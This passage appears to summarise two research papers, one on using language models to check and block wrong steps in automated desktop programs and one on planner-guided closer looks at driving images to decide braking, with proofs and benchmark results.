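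Suh and colleagues tested two models at a threshold of 0.78. They produced 24 steps that the check should block by taking programs that worked and starting them from altered states, for example with a dialog in the way.

| Checking model | Correct runs interrupted | Bad steps let through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 |

Neither model is good at both. The sample of bad steps is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 6 of 24 is about 10% to 47%. One column counts runs and the other counts steps. The programs average about six checked steps, so if the errors are independent, interrupting 8.4% of runs means wrongly blocking only about 1.5% of steps. A check typically takes about 1.5 seconds.

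As in the braking decision, the right balance between wrong blocks and wrong passes depends on the consequences of each. Suh and colleagues assume that a wrong block is worse, because people who automate a routine task want it to run without interruption. They rely on separate safeguards for irreversible actions such as payments. Where a wrong step has serious consequences, a designer would accept more interruptions.

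The check also needs the reason for each step. Closing an application can look destructive, but it may be necessary so that a later step can edit its file. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the checked steps had no explanatory comment, so another model wrote the reasons before the test. When the check blocks a step, the program can hand the task to a general agent, be sent back for repair or ask a person. How much the check increases the share of finished tasks depends on how well this next stage works.

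### Looking again where it could change the action

Detecting distant objects requires high-resolution pictures, which take a lot of computation to process. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to decide which parts of a picture deserve a closer look. The program runs a detector on a small copy of the picture, and the planner computes a first action. The program then inserts imaginary objects at many positions and records where one would change the action. These positions form the sensitivity field. It also finds the support, a set of detected objects that is enough to justify the current action. It runs the detector at high resolution only on the parts of the picture that show the field or the support, updates the scene and repeats until no new parts remain to check.

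For example, suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second and must stop for any stationary object in its path. It slows down if stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, and brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5. It considers objects up to 80 metres away. The small picture shows a stopped car 50 metres ahead, which requires a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 50) = 2.25 metres per second squared, so the action is "slow down". An unseen object would change the action only if it were within about 32 metres, where the car would have to brake hard. The program therefore checks the stopped car and the first 32 metres of the path. If the stopped car turns out to be in the next lane, the action becomes "keep going". Any object in the path within 80 metres could now change the action, so the program checks the rest of that distance.

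Pham and colleagues prove that the final action is exactly the one that the planner would choose after high-resolution detection on the whole picture, under four conditions:

- Objects that make no difference one at a time make no difference together.
- The support is sufficient. Removing any other detections leaves the action unchanged, even if one object outside the field is added.
- The detector finds the same objects in a part of the picture as it would find there in the whole picture.
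- Every object that the high-resolution detector would find in the field has its centre in a part that the program has checked.

The proof for the braking car is short. The program has confirmed the objects that justify the current action, so the full high-resolution scene requires at least that much braking. It doesn't require more, because any object that did would lie in the field, and the program would already have found it and braked harder.

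The first two conditions concern the planner. Pham and colleagues prove that they hold for controllers in which the most demanding object sets the action, and for planners that choose from a fixed list of paths by comparing each path's worst object. They can fail for a planner that adds up the demands of several objects. The last two conditions hold only approximately on real pictures, and nothing checks them during operation. Cutting out part of a picture removes context and may cut an object in two. A finite grid of imaginary objects can miss a position that matters.

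The researchers tested the method with a braking controller on three sets of driving pictures. The method used 22% to 27% of the pixels that full high-resolution detection needs. In the table, agreement is the share of pictures for which the method led to the same action as full high-resolution detection. The last two columns give the share of situations requiring braking, according to human annotations, in which the car braked.

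| Pictures | Agreement, small picture only | Agreement, with closer look | Braking situations caught, full detection | Braking situations caught, closer look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 92.7% | 98.7% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Argoverse 2 | 85.3% | 98.2% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| Argoverse-HD | 78.8% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 49.3% |

When the researchers simulated the last two conditions holding exactly, agreement rose to 99.7–99.9%. This supports the theorem, but agreement with full detection is a limited goal because full detection itself missed 18% to 48% of the situations that required braking. The closer look missed slightly more of them but braked unnecessarily less often. It cannot recover an object that the high-resolution detector also misses.

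With the full method, the program corrected 87% to 92% of the wrong first actions. Without the support, it corrected only 39% to 44%, and without the field, it corrected 5 to 11 percentage points fewer than with the full method. The field matters most when the small picture misses the object that should determine the action. In those cases, the method agreed with full detection 13 to 17 percentage points more often than a detector that processed the whole picture at medium resolution, even though that detector used more pixels.

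A closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator covered 155 routes, each run three times. The car braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run with the closer look and 3.97 times with full detection. Avoidable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with the closer look and 1.1% with full detection, but these amount to only about two and five collisions, too few to establish a difference.
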